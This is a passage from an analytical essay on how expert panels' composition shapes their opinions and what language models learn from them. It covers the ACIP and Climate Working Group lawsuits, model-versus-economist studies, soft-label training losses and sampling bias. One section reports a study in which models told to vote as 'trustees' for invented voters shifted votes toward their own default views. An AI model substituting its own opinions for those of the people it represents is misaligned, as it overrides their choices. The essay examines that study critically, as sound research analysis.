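The government had defended the new committee as a balanced group whose members had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. On appeal, it has concentrated on whether a court can intervene. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, argue for the government that appointing someone to an advisory committee has no legal consequences. They say the consequences come later, if the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, so the adoption would be the action to challenge. For the same reason, they argue that the committee's composition has not harmed the plaintiffs.

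They also argue that the legal standard for balance is unsettled and that Murphy never said which standard he applied. They call his review of each member's qualifications "judicial credentialing" and say other plaintiffs could use it against committees across the government. Levi similarly told The Defender that he did not understand how a judge could be qualified to assess the members.

The point about the standard is strong, because Murphy said he had not used a mathematical formula, and an agency that wanted to comply could not learn from his ruling how many vaccine experts would be enough. Levi's objection is less persuasive, because it would apply to almost anyone outside the field who has to choose an expert, including the politician who appointed him. Like Goldman's novice, Murphy had to judge experts from outside their field, and he relied on credentials, publications and the department's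 own written criteria.

Woodward and Zorn also complain that the order suspended members whom Murphy had not found unqualified, four by the count above. At the hearing on October 6, 2026, some of the appeal judges seemed to share the concern about the remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the court had the authority to block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

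Meanwhile, the department had rewritten the membership rule. The charter must be renewed every two years, and it expired on April 1, two weeks after the ruling. The old version set requirements for the people selected, according to CDC's *ACIP Charter*. The new one requires members to "collectively represent a balanced range" of scientific, clinical and public health expertise, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. It also provides for members with knowledge of "recovery from serious vaccine injuries", according to HealthDay's *New Rules May Allow Broader Picks for CDC Vaccine Panel* (2026), and directs the committee to consider gaps in safety research and other countries' schedules.

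A department spokesman called the changes routine and said they did not signal a broader shift in policy (OrthoAtlanta, *HHS Updates Vaccine Panel Requirements After Judge's Decision*, 2026). Critics think they will make it easier for Kennedy to appoint opponents of vaccines. The new wording weakens the argument that every member must be an expert on vaccines, since a transplant surgeon could contribute to a "range" of clinical expertise without knowing much about immunisation. But the act still refers to the committee's functions, so a court could find that a committee with very few vaccine experts is unable to perform them.

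The committee was still frozen in early December 2026. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that the CDC had opened nominations for new members, but Kennedy had not seated replacements. In mid-November the appeal was still pending, and the committee had by then cancelled three meetings. The next meeting is set for February 24–26, 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter article sympathetic to Kennedy's policies.

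The two sides disagree about why the seats are empty. The government's lawyer told the appeal judges that any new appointments would end up back in court, while Siri says the department could have appointed another committee at any time. A government victory on appeal would not revive the new committee's votes, because the government has challenged only the suspension of the appointments.

### The Climate Working Group

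The Energy Department's Climate Working Group raised a different problem, because its members had more obvious qualifications. In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers known for disputing mainstream assessments of climate change. John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer are climate scientists, Steven Koonin is a physicist, and Ross McKitrick is an economist.

Their report, published that July, accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet. It argues, however, that the warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.

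The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025, and the department dissolved the group the following month. On January 30, 2026, Judge William Young, who sits in the same Massachusetts court as Murphy, ruled that the department had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act. He rejected the argument that the group was exempt because it had merely met to exchange facts or information. The act requires open meetings and public records as well as balance, so the case concerned secrecy as much as the choice of members.

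Young's declaration was about how the department had set up and run the group. It did not find that the report's scientific claims were false, which the act does not require a court to decide, or specify how many mainstream scientists a lawful group would have needed. It is therefore a misuse of the judgment to cite it as proof that the report was wrong about the climate, or to treat the lack of a scientific ruling as an endorsement.

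### Deciding who is qualified

The vaccine ruling depended mainly on whether the members had relevant expertise. The climate group shows that a panel can have considerable relevant expertise and still represent only one side of a debate. An organiser has to judge first who is qualified and then whether their views are balanced, because balance means little until someone has decided whose views count.

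An invented example shows why. Suppose a 15-member committee votes on whether to recommend a vaccine:

| | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six vaccine specialists | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Nine other members | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Whole committee | 7 | 8 | 47% |

The whole committee looks almost perfectly balanced, but its specialists are five to one in favour. Choosing similar numbers of members for each opinion in a public debate can therefore hide a strong consensus among the people who know the subject best.

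Even among qualified people, "balanced" can mean at least two things. If 5 percent of climate researchers agree with the working group, a panel that mirrors the profession should have one such member in 20. A panel meant to set out the arguments on each side might have ten in 20. The second panel would help find weaknesses in both sides' arguments, but readers could learn almost nothing from its members' votes about how common each view is. RAND recruited both camps in the gun debate for a similar purpose, and chose not to average their views.

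Deciding who is qualified can also affect the balance of views. Murphy required expertise in vaccines rather than in medicine or public health generally. People who devote their careers to vaccines probably think better of them than other doctors do, either because of the evidence or because people who already favor vaccines choose the field. If Siri's complaint that the old committee neglected safety were true, it would be an example of this problem.

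A narrow definition of expertise need not exclude critics, though. The old charter accepted specialists in assessing vaccine safety, who could be very critical of a particular vaccine. One could check Siri's complaint by counting how many of the 17 dismissed members had worked on safety and reading what they said about it in public meetings. If few had worked on safety, the remedy would be to appoint more safety researchers rather than people who have not studied vaccines.

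It is also reasonable to include some members from outside the field. The committee considers economic analyses and practical obstacles to vaccination as well as medical evidence, so an expert in supply chains could help with some questions. But expertise in supply chains does not qualify someone to judge whether a vaccine causes heart problems. Every committee member has an equal vote on every question, whereas a survey can record which respondents are qualified to answer each one.

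### What a dataset would record

A developer who wanted to teach a model what experts think might take an official committee as a convenient source. Here is what the dataset would contain for the two committees:

| Committee and date | Statement | Recorded opinion |
|---|---|---|
| ACIP, early 2025 | Newborns should routinely receive the hepatitis B vaccine, even if the mother tests negative | Yes, as a standing recommendation |
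| ACIP, December 2025 | The same | No, with at most 3 of 11 in favour |
| ACIP, since March 2026 | The same | No valid new vote |
| Energy Department, before the group | Warming is less economically damaging than commonly believed | No opinion from this group |
| Climate Working Group, July 2025 | The same | Yes, as the joint view of all five authors |
| Energy Department, after the group's dissolution | The same | No new opinion, but the report still exists |

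A model trained on the December 2025 vote would learn that 73 percent of vaccine experts reject routine vaccination at birth for these infants. A model trained a year earlier would learn that official experts recommend it. The difference reflects a change in the committee's membership, not a change of mind among vaccine researchers. The dataset would also need to mark the December vote as suspended, since the original record remains online.

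The climate report would produce an even more lopsided label, because a jointly signed document appears to have unanimous support from its authors. Pooling it with a larger survey would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that 5 percent of respondents in a broad survey of climate researchers share the group's view. If a developer treats the survey and the group as two expert sources with equal weight, the pooled share is

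0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 100% = 52.5%.

A view that one researcher in 20 holds would become the majority view. If the survey had 95 respondents and each person counted equally, the share would be about 10 percent. That is still about twice the survey's figure, because the five were chosen for their opinions.

Gaps in a committee's record can also mislead. In August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for adults 50 and over. ACIP could not vote on it, so the vaccine has no recommendation. A dataset that coded every vaccine as either "recommended" or "not recommended" would group it with vaccines the committee had reviewed and rejected.

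## How closely language models match the Clark Center economists

Official committees may give a developer few usable votes, but the Clark Center panel has published economists' answers to hundreds of statements since 2011. Language models' training data probably includes many of those answers, so researchers can test how well models reproduce the panel before anyone trains them to do so.

Gürdal and Torul gave 885 of the panel's statements to 15 models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They used the same prompt each time, instructing the model to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", explain the choice in a sentence or two, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The models could not choose "no opinion". They set each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero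 so that it would give the same answer every time.

### Matching the most common answer

A model's answer counted as a match if it was the panel's most common answer. Match rates ranged from 45.2 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 64.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Counting answers one step away as matches too raised the range to 78 to 97 percent. But a model that answered "agree" to everything would pass this looser test whenever the panel's most common answer was "strongly agree", "agree" or "uncertain".

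The economists gave the most common answer 52.4 percent of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models did. This does not make the models better economists. The 52.4 percent is roughly the average share of respondents who chose the most common answer. A model that reproduced the panel's opinion distribution perfectly, by drawing each answer at random from it, would also match about 52 percent of the time and would rank below most of the models in the study. A model scores best by giving the most common answer every time, which does not help a developer who wants to report how experts divide.

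A test of distributional alignment would compare the shares. One common measure adds up the differences and halves the total:

distance = ½ × Σ |panel's share − model's share|

Suppose 40 percent of a panel agree, 35 percent are uncertain and 25 percent disagree. A model that answers only "agree" gets a full match, but its distance from the panel is 60 percentage points. A model that puts the shares at 35, 40 and 25 percent is 5 points away, but it fails to match because its leading answer is "uncertain".

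Gürdal and Torul collected one answer per question from each model, so nobody can calculate this distance for a single model on a single question. They can only compare totals over all the questions:

| Answer | Economists | Economists, abstentions removed | 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
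| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or no reply | 17.9% | – | – |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, since the models could not abstain. The economists strongly agreed about one time in six, and the models almost never did. But when "agree" and "strongly agree" are combined, the economists agreed 57 percent of the time and the models 60 percent. The models were uncertain half as often as the economists and disagreed more often. The models also differed considerably from one another. Grok 4.1 answered "uncertain" to fewer than one question in 100, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about one in three.

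An older study of climate policy also found that a model usually agreed with the majority but still answered differently from most experts. Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024), in *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT a survey that almost 800 researchers from many disciplines had completed. Its answers matched the majority's on eight of ten statements about carbon pricing. But it gave the maximum score to all four criteria for judging a policy: effectiveness, efficiency, equity and feasibility. Only 6.5 percent of the researchers did that, while a third gave the maximum to just one.

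### Questions that divide the economists

The models did worse where the economists disagreed. Gürdal and Torul measured error as the number of steps between a model's answer and the panel's most common one. The error was about 0.08 steps larger for each additional 10 percentage points of "uncertain" votes, and 0.43 steps larger for each additional point in the spread (standard deviation) of the votes. Models also seemed to do worse on recent statements, but most of that trend disappeared once the researchers controlled for disagreement on the panel.

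The test itself produces part of this result. If 38 percent of the panel agree and 36 percent disagree, a model that answers "disagree" counts as two steps off, even though its answer matches almost as many economists as "agree" would.

Every model matched the panel less often on questions about what governments should do than on other questions, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. This is consistent with policy preferences being harder to learn from economic research than estimates of effects. But the researchers sorted the questions by keyword, and the economists may have been more divided on the "should" questions.

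A model could report lower confidence to signal a divided panel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this to some extent, and its confidence fell by about 2.5 points out of 10 for each extra point of standard deviation in the panel's answers. Grok 4.1's confidence fell by 0.7 points and averaged 8.4, although the model matched the panel less than half the time. Even a well-judged confidence rating would be a poor substitute for a soft label, because a 6 out of 10 beside "agree" does not show whether the other economists were uncertain or opposed.

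### How much the models resemble one another

Asking several models instead of one seems unlikely to recover the distribution of economists' opinions, because models agree with each other much more often than economists do. Pairs of models gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for pairs of economists. On the third of questions that divided the economists most, the figures were 61.0 and 31.2 percent. Choosing models from different companies hardly helps, since such pairs agreed 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent for models from the same company.

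Some of this similarity arises because the models mostly stick to fewer of the five answers than the economists do. If answers were drawn at random in each group's proportions from the table above, two models would agree about 44 percent of the time and two economists about 28 percent. That difference could account for roughly half of the 30-point gap. The rest is harder to explain this way, and answers are also much more correlated between pairs of models (0.65) than between pairs of economists (0.37).

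Models also agree closely with one another on other political subjects. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) asked nine models from eight laboratories to place Middle Eastern and North African parties on political scales. Their agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Gara warns that this shows only that the ratings are reproducible, because models trained on overlapping text may share a bias that comparing them can't detect. In a small pilot, making one model work from cited documents changed its ratings more than switching to a different model did.

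Goldman's argument about followers implies that 15 models agreeing on a claim support it much less than 15 economists who reached the same view separately, because the models are likely to share mistakes.

### Which economists the models resemble

Gürdal and Torul also tested whether models side with particular kinds of economist. For each question, they recorded whether the model's answer matched each panelist's, then estimated how much the chance of a match rose if the panelist had a Nobel Prize or worked at certain institutions. They counted Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as interventionist "saltwater" institutions, and Chicago and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, as free-market "freshwater" ones. The figures are percentage points, relative to panelists without a Nobel Prize at other institutions:

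| Model | Nobel laureate | Saltwater | Freshwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

They describe a "freshwater bias" that is statistically significant in 13 of the 15 models. But that test compares freshwater economists with panelists at places such as Yale and Princeton, not with saltwater economists, whose figures are also positive. The freshwater figure is higher than the saltwater one in only ten of the 15 models. Even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference is only 1.9 points, a little over twice its standard error on a rough calculation.

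Abstentions may explain some of these small differences. The calculation includes questions on which a panelist gave no opinion or did not reply, and a model cannot match a missing answer. Suppose a model matches 45 percent of the answers panelists give. If laureates left four fewer questions in 100 unanswered than their colleagues did, the model would match them 1.8 percentage points more often, even if both groups held the same opinions. The researchers think the laureates' views are over-represented in the training text, which is possible, but they would need to remove the abstentions to test it.

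The comparison between continents is weaker still. All 15 models matched the American panel more often than the European one, with the largest gap, 3.2 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gürdal and Torul connect this with training text that is mostly in English and about the United States. However, the two panels share only one question in their dataset, so the European questions may simply have been harder to match.

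### Why the votes and the written reasons point in opposite directions

The models' written reasons seemed to lean towards saltwater economists instead. To measure this, Gürdal and Torul first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications for every statement, one for each possible answer. They then used an OpenAI model to convert these samples and the 15 models' reasons into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings would have similar numbers. Finally, they turned the similarities into shares:

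share of answer k = exp(s_k / 0.01) / Σ_j exp(s_j / 0.01)

Here s_k is the similarity between the model's reasons and the sample for answer k. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences, so if the similarities to two samples are 0.80 and 0.78, the first sample gets more than seven times the share of the second.

By this measure, "strongly agree" has an average share of 22.3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent of the votes. Gürdal and Torul think the models' reasons show conviction that later training stops them from expressing in their votes. A simpler explanation is that the measure cannot reliably distinguish "agree" from "strongly agree", because a good argument for one is usually a good argument for the other. The text-based scores also matched the panel's most common answer only 28 to 38 percent of the time, much less often than the votes did, as one would expect from a noisy measure.

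To place the models politically, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three well-known economists: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of Hoover. The models' average distances from the simulated economists were nearly equal, at 1.10 for Acemoglu, 1.12 for Saez and 1.16 for Cochrane. But on the 346 questions where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane differed by at least two steps, 14 of the 15 models were closer to Acemoglu.

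But each result depends on one model's imitations of three economists. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated Cochrane's views, almost any moderate answer would seem closer to Acemoglu. Comparing the imitations with the economists' real votes, where those exist, would show how accurate the imitations are.

The two results can also both be correct, because they compare the models with different people. Suppose that most Chicago economists agree with a statement, slightly fewer Harvard economists do, and the simulated Cochrane strongly disagrees. A model that answers "agree" will match the Chicago economists most often but be far from the simulated Cochrane's answer. The two results therefore don't show that models reason like one school and vote like the other.

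### Published findings instead of a panel

Whether a model leans left depends on what it is compared with. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) varied the features of economic policies and found that a model prioritized employment, which the paper treats as a sign of left-wing views. The experiment did not include economists, so it cannot show whether they would have given employment less weight.

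*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared models with published research. It drew on *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. For each finding, a model reads about the setting and predicts whether one thing raised another, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. Four models also judged, without seeing the result, what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. In 878 of these, the published result matched one side's expectation, the interventionist's in 507 cases and the free-market supporter's in 371.

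These are the percentages of results that the models predicted correctly:

| | Interventionist results | Free-market results |
|---|---|---|
| 13 commercial models (average) | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| 7 open models (average) | 66.1% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |

All of the 20 models except those in the last three rows did better on interventionist results. The average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points when Lee and colleagues compared findings on similar subjects and of similar estimated difficulty. The gap varied by subject, from 20.2 points in healthcare to 1.0 in trade.

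The gap could arise from models absorbing the balance of the literature, even without an ideological preference. Interventionist results made up 57.7 percent of the 878 published results. A model that recalled 32 percent of the results and guessed the rest in the same proportions as the published ones would be right on about 71 percent of the interventionist results and 61 percent of the free-market ones. The actual averages were close to this, at 70.3 and 59.8 percent, though this does not prove that models guess in this way.

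Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published record may itself be skewed by which questions researchers study and which results are publishable. They also found the gap in two Qwen models before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that the gap was wider afterwards.

A published finding also differs from a panel's opinion. The sign of an effect in one country and decade may not hold elsewhere, while the Clark Center usually asks for a general judgement. Economists may find individual results hard to predict. *EconCausal* tested three economists on one task, with ten questions each, and they got 23 percent right (seven of 30), compared with 50 percent for commercial models. That is a small sample, and the three specialised in different fields. But if larger samples confirmed the gap, a model could beat economists on this benchmark by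 remembering more papers, without being a better judge of policy.

### Whose interests the model is told to serve

The prompt in "Silicon Experts" gave the models a single role. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, show how much the role can matter. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and asked four models to vote on their behalf. As a "delegate", the model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how good a yes or a no would be for that person in the short and long term. The researchers then combined the estimates:

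value of a vote = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value

The trustee voted for whichever option had the higher value. In another version, the model scored six consecutive five-year periods and the researchers gave later periods less weight. They also asked each model for its default vote, without describing a voter.

On ten contested policies, the trustee's votes moved towards the default when the long term counted most. For GPT-4o, the share of votes that agreed with the default rose from 63 to 83 percent. Average support for more immigration across the four models went from 59 to 92 percent. The change came mostly from Republican and low-income voters, as the shares agreeing with the default show:

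| Invented voters | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |

Fulay and colleagues judged that experts largely agree on five further issues: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. On these issues, the trustee's votes generally moved towards the experts' position, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75 percent to nearly 100 percent.

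The improvement is weak evidence for trustees because every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five issues. A model that simply replaced the voter's opinion with its own would have produced the same improvement. To tell whether a model was acting as a trustee or substituting its own opinion, the researchers would need issues on which its default contradicts the experts. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served their interests.

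The experiment suggests that a model may give three different answers to the same question about minimum wages if it is told to answer as an economist, to predict the share of Clark Center panelists giving each answer, or to advise a low-paid worker. A match rate from one prompt therefore describes the model's performance only in that role.

### What a resemblance can establish

Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' apparent expertise often depends on how densely the training text covers a question, though they did not measure that coverage. For their most direct evidence, they compared two older models' errors on statements from just before and just after each model's training data ended. The error of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose abruptly by about 0.2 steps on the later statements, which suggests that it had memorised some earlier answers. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku showed no such change.

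The prompt may have encouraged models to reproduce memorised poll results instead of assessing the statements, because it described each statement as an "IGM poll question", using the panel's former name. A better test would leave out the name and use statements the panel has not yet answered.

Even a model that has not memorised the panel's results could match them, because the panelists' conclusions also appear in textbooks and newspapers, or because companies adjust their models' answers after the initial training. When Salekpay and colleagues asked ChatGPT which disciplines and sources its answers drew on, it listed plausible ones but could not quantify how much each contributed. To measure the effect of particular texts, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them.

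Matching the panel doesn't make a model's answers correct, as Gürdal and Torul acknowledge. If most panelists are mistaken about a policy's effects, a model that gives the correct answer will score lower. The comparison is more useful for finding subjects that need attention. On health, education and welfare, for example, the models answered "agree" 72.4 percent of the time and the economists 40.4 percent. A developer who found such a gap would have to read the research to decide whether to correct the model.

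## What a model learns when it is trained on a panel's answers

If a model gives only one answer to a question on which the Clark Center economists disagree, its developer can train it further on the economists' answers. This usually moves the model closer to the panel's distribution of answers. It doesn't correct a poor choice of panelists, and it can change the model's answers to questions the panel never considered.

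### From answers to a training loss

Suppose 40 economists say whether a tariff would raise consumer prices, and 22 answer yes, 12 no and six uncertain. Dividing each count by 40 gives the soft label: 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The model assigns its own probability to each answer. Training compares the two sets of numbers by means of a loss, which is larger the worse they match, and adjusts the model slightly in whatever direction lowers it. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

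H(p, q) = −Σ p(answer) × log q(answer)

Here p is the panel's share for each answer and q is the model's probability for it. Training on the 40 answers one at a time also moves the model toward the panel's shares, because the average loss over those answers is the same sum. Training only on the most common answer changes the target, because it replaces the shares with 1 for yes and 0 for everything else.

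To find where the loss is lowest, it helps to split it in two, as Singh and colleagues do:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p/q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p × log p, is the panel's entropy. It measures how divided the panelists are, and nothing the model does can change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on the model. It is never negative, because log x is never greater than x − 1:

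−D(p‖q) = Σ p × log(q/p) ≤ Σ p × (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

The last step holds because both sets of numbers add up to 1. The two sides are equal only when q = p for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the panel's shares exactly. These are the losses for four possible models (using natural logarithms):

| Model's probabilities (yes, no, uncertain) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
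| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.975 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 1.028 |
| One third each | 1.099 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.406 |

Suppose the second row gives the true shares among all economists who study trade, and the panel came from a few departments that lean towards yes. A model that described the profession accurately would have a higher loss than one that copied the panel, so training would push it away from the accurate answer. Testing the model on questions held back from training would not reveal the problem if the same panel had answered those too.

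A one-sided panel can look like better data. If the organisers had invited like-minded economists, and 36 of the 40 had said yes and four no, the lowest possible loss would be 0.325 instead of 0.975. A developer who compared two datasets by their final loss would prefer the one with less disagreement.

Like D(p‖q), the reversed divergence D(q‖p) is zero when q = p, so Singh and colleagues are wrong to say that it would be lowest for a model that puts all its probability on the most common answer. The order matters when a model cannot match the shares exactly. D(p‖q) becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that some panelists chose, which gives small minorities some protection. The mistake does not affect their experiments, which used the ordinary cross-entropy.

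### Sampling error and a biased frame

The panel's share is itself only an estimate. If the 40 economists were a random sample of a large profession, the standard error of a share would be √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula that *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) uses for an American election poll. For the 55 percent who said yes, this is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) = 0.079,

or 7.9 percentage points. About 95 percent of random samples fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the share in the profession could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent.

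A larger panel reduces this error but not an error in the sampling frame. Suppose that 55 percent of the people in the frame would say yes, but only 45 percent of the whole profession would. The last column combines the two errors as √(bias² + standard error²):

| Panel size | Standard error | 95% range around 55% | Typical error against the true 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 points | 40–70% | 12.7 points |
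| 400 | 2.5 points | 50–60% | 10.3 points |
| 4,000 | 0.8 points | 53–57% | 10.0 points |

Recruiting a hundred times as many people removes only about a fifth of the error. It also makes the result more misleading, because the true figure lies inside the range for 40 people but well outside the other two ranges. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* calls this the Big Data Paradox, a term from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives an extreme case, in which answers from 2.3 million potential American voters would have estimated Donald Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400 people who answered fully and truthfully.

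*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes Meng's way of dividing such an error into three parts. In symbols,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where f is the fraction of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, and ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and giving a particular answer. If 40 economists answer out of a profession of 10,000, a correlation of just 0.013 produces the 10-point error above. A random draw will often produce a correlation that large by luck, but luck favours yes in some draws and no in others, whereas a faulty frame errs in the same direction every time.

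Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that this framework is suited only to estimating a figure for a population and does not account for measurement error. Both points apply to expert panels. A panel whose bias stays constant can still show whether opinion changed after an important study. A vague word such as "substantially" can distort the answers of even a perfectly drawn sample.

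The same people answer every question on a standing panel, so a model trained on their answers can learn the panel's sampling error. If chance gives the panel a few too many free-market economists, its answers will lean the same way on bailouts, school vouchers and the minimum wage. The model will then learn that lean as if it were the profession's, much as it would if the panel had been drawn from a biased sampling frame. If different economists answered each question, their sampling errors would tend to cancel over hundreds of questions.

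### Training on survey shares

Experiments on this kind of training have mostly used opinion polls of the general public. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on the answers to 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Each prompt named a group, such as people living in the American South, and the soft label was that group's opinion distribution. They then tested the models on 22 groups, using Pew questions on topics left out of training and 133 questions from a survey by another institution. These are the average distances for their largest model, Llama-3-70B, on a measure that counts a near miss on an ordered scale as less serious than a distant one:

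| | Pew questions | Other survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, without training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Fresh sample of the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is the practical limit, since even two samples of the same people differ a little. Training removed about two fifths of the avoidable distance on the Pew questions and half on the other survey. The models also improved on groups they had not been trained on.

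In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) used a much smaller model and did not name any group. Training reduced the average distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on seven others. The match improved in every combination but one, and it improved most when the model trained on politics or COVID-19 and was tested on questions about trust in institutions.

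Jo attributes the better match on unasked questions to connections between topics. That is likely part of the explanation, but the model may also have learned to spread its probability across more answers. Before training, it put too much probability on a single answer, and spreading out all its answers by the same amount cut the distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Training on any topic could teach a model to do this. The better match therefore does not prove that the model extended the respondents' opinions to the unasked questions.

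### How a panel's leanings spread to other questions

A model uses many of the same internal connections to answer different questions, so training that makes it more likely to answer "yes" to one tax question can also change its answers about welfare or immigration. If the training text often links those positions, the answers may shift together.

A better test of whether this happens is to compare two copies of a model trained on differently composed groups. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) did this in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, using simulated users who were 90 percent Democrats for one copy and 90 percent Republicans for the other. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 survey questions. A simulated user then preferred the answer most popular with their party in Pew's data and rejected the least popular, and training made the preferred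 answers more likely.

Törnberg and colleagues tested the two copies of each model on 160 unseen questions that strongly divide the parties. Averaged over five runs per model, the copies gave different answers to 40.9 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave the more Democratic answers on average.

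They also removed a whole subject from training, such as economic policy and welfare, and tested the copies on that subject alone. Qwen's copies still disagreed on 34 to 40 percent of questions, depending on the prompt, and in the expected direction. Mistral's copies differed in a consistent direction mainly on economic policy and welfare, while the direction of GPT-OSS's differences varied with the subject and the wording. For some models, then, training on a panel's answers also changes answers on subjects left out of training, but a developer could not predict those changes from the panel's answers.

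Some of the disagreement is probably random, but the study can't show how much because it had no pairs that trained separately on the same mix of users. A smaller experiment gives a rough idea. When both copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from the overall population, they disagreed on 3.8 percent of questions, compared with 31.9 percent when they learned from separate audiences. That was a single run of one small model, so the random share could well be higher elsewhere.

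With the same small model, training on a larger panel from a skewed frame made each copy fit its own audience more closely. As the number of simulated users per question rose from 10 to 20 to 50, with the party mix unchanged, disagreement between the copies rose from 20.6 to 26.9 to 32.9 percent.

A 90 to 10 split would be extreme for the users of a commercial chatbot, as Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge, but not for an academic field. In the 2016 registration study, the economists registered with either main party were a little less lopsided than that, and the historians more so. The simulated users were less realistic in another way. If 51 percent of Democrats preferred one answer and 49 percent another, every simulated Democrat chose the first. Soft labels would have kept the 49 percent. With them, the targets for the two copies would differ by

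(0.9D + 0.1R) − (0.1D + 0.9R) = 0.8 × (D − R),

where D and R are the shares of each party choosing an answer. A 20-point gap between the parties would become a 16-point gap between the targets, which often would not change the most likely answer.

Feedback from real people had smaller effects. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models separately on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The toxicity difference is about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings.

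Ali and colleagues found that group differences in ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's. In a separate experiment, however, training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 gained from training on ratings of emotional awareness. The differences between groups may have been too small to have a measurable effect on the other quality. Toxicity and emotional awareness also lack the partisan link between opinions on taxes and immigration, so the two studies do not really conflict.

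### When the dataset omits respondents' groups

A developer may later decide that a panel had the wrong mix and want to reweight it. This is impossible if the dataset contains only the pooled shares. Suppose it records that 55 percent of a panel of academics and practitioners answered yes. All of these panels fit:

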